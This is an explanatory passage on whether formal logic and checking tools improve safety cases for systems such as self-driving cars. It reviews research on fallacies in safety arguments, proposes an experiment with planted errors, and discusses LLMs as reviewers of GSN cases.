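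How much formal checking would help depends on which mistakes people make. William Greenwell and colleagues looked for fallacies in real safety arguments and published a classification in 2006. It includes circular reasoning, which a tool can detect. But a tool that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises cannot detect other fallacies in the classification, such as using anecdotes as proof or omitting important evidence like a failed brake test.

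Neither side has much experimental support. In 2015, Graydon found little evidence that formal arguments were worthwhile and called for more research. In 2017, he and Michael Holloway found similarly weak support for related techniques that calculate how confident a reader should be in an argument. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible result rather than a controlled experiment, and Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results.

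In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could plant errors in a safety case, give one group of assessors a prose version and another a formal version with a checking tool, and count the errors each group finds. The planted errors would have to include false assumptions and ambiguous terms as well as faulty logic, or the experiment would be biased towards the tool.

Until such results exist, it is probably sensible to formalise the steps that are already mathematical. For example, a prover can check the argument that a car will not hit pedestrians if its brakes, sensors and planner meet their specifications, which is too complicated to trust to intuition. Whether tests on 40 roads show that the brakes are good enough for a particular city depends on which roads they were, and writing that step as an implication would add little. Assurance 2.0, the approach behind *A Scalable Framework for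 Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, asks developers to make their reasoning deductive where they can, but also to record reviewers' doubts and their own answers to them.

Large language models can review arguments in ordinary English, so they may save authorities some work without requiring everyone to write in logic. *LLMs as Judges* is a step towards automatic review of GSN cases. However, a language model's verdict comes with no proof, so before relying on a model, an authority would want to know how many planted errors it misses.
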